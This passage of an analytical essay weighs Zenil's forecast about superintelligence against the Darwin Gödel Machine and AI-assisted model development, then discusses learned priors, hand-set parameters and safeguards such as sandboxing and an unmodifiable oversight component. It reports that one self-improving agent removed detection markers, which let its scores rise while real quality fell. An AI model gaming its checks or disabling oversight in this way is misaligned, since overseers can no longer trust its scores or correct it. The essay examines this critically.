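Zenil claims in the title of a paper that artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the singularity are "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". In the January version, this meant combining neural networks with a search for short programs, guided by approximations of the universal prior. Zenil called this general approach the only viable way to avoid collapse. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't search for short programs in this way, yet it more than doubled its scores on both tests. Anthropic's language models are also improving faster than before, and most of the acceleration comes from AI help. On this reading, both cases are evidence against the forecast.

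The revised paper sets a much weaker requirement. A neural network meets it by building models that a computer can run, testing them with tools, revising them when they fail and keeping the improvements. Coding agents already do much of this when they write a program, run it and correct the errors. The requirement therefore gives little reason to expect progress to stop soon, but the paper states that it derives no date for superintelligence.

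Zenil's narrower claim, that a model can't sustain improvement by imitating itself without an independent check, has held up. According to the revised paper, it would be refuted by a system that kept making verifiable discoveries across changing subjects with neither independent tests nor an equivalent of model-building. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor Anthropic's research refutes it, because programming tests check the first, and staff and many kinds of tests check the second. Most of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where independent checks are easiest. A better test of Zenil's view would be whether progress is as fast in work whose quality is expensive or slow to judge.

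### What takes the place of the prior

None of these self-improving systems has an explicit list of weighted hypotheses. Their implicit prior on a new problem comes mainly from a trained language model, and so from its architecture, training data and training settings. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model also determines which rewrites an agent is likely to propose. If the model rarely proposes a certain kind of change, the system rarely tests it, however useful it might be. The test results are evidence about the rewrites the system does try.

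People set at least nine features of the system by hand: the language models, the starting tools, the tests, the number of tasks at each stage, the rule for choosing parents, the rule for joining the archive, the number of rounds, the time limits, and the 40 per cent score an agent needs before it gets a larger test. Zhang and colleagues call the 40 per cent threshold a heuristic and based it on the noise in early runs. The count excludes the much larger number of choices made in training the language models.

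The argument against hand-set parameters applies more strongly to some of these choices than to others. If the 40 per cent threshold is too high, promising agents get less testing and progress slows, which the designers can measure by trying another value. A badly chosen test is more dangerous because the system's scores can rise while it gets worse at something the test leaves out. This happened within a single experiment when the agent removed the detection markers.

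These systems show that an AI can improve itself without an explicit universal prior, but not that the learned prior would be safe in an agent that cannot undo its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and discarded agents that had lost the ability to edit code. An agent that lost this ability while modifying its only copy could not have repaired itself. The learned prior is also hard to inspect, since nobody can read from a network's parameters what probability it assigns to a particular disaster. Good results on programming tasks reveal little about the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes of irreversible actions, because the tests exclude such actions.

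Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might include a part that the agent can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. That part would itself be a rule that people set by hand. It would work only as long as the agent could neither disable it nor change what it measures, as the agent that removed the markers did.
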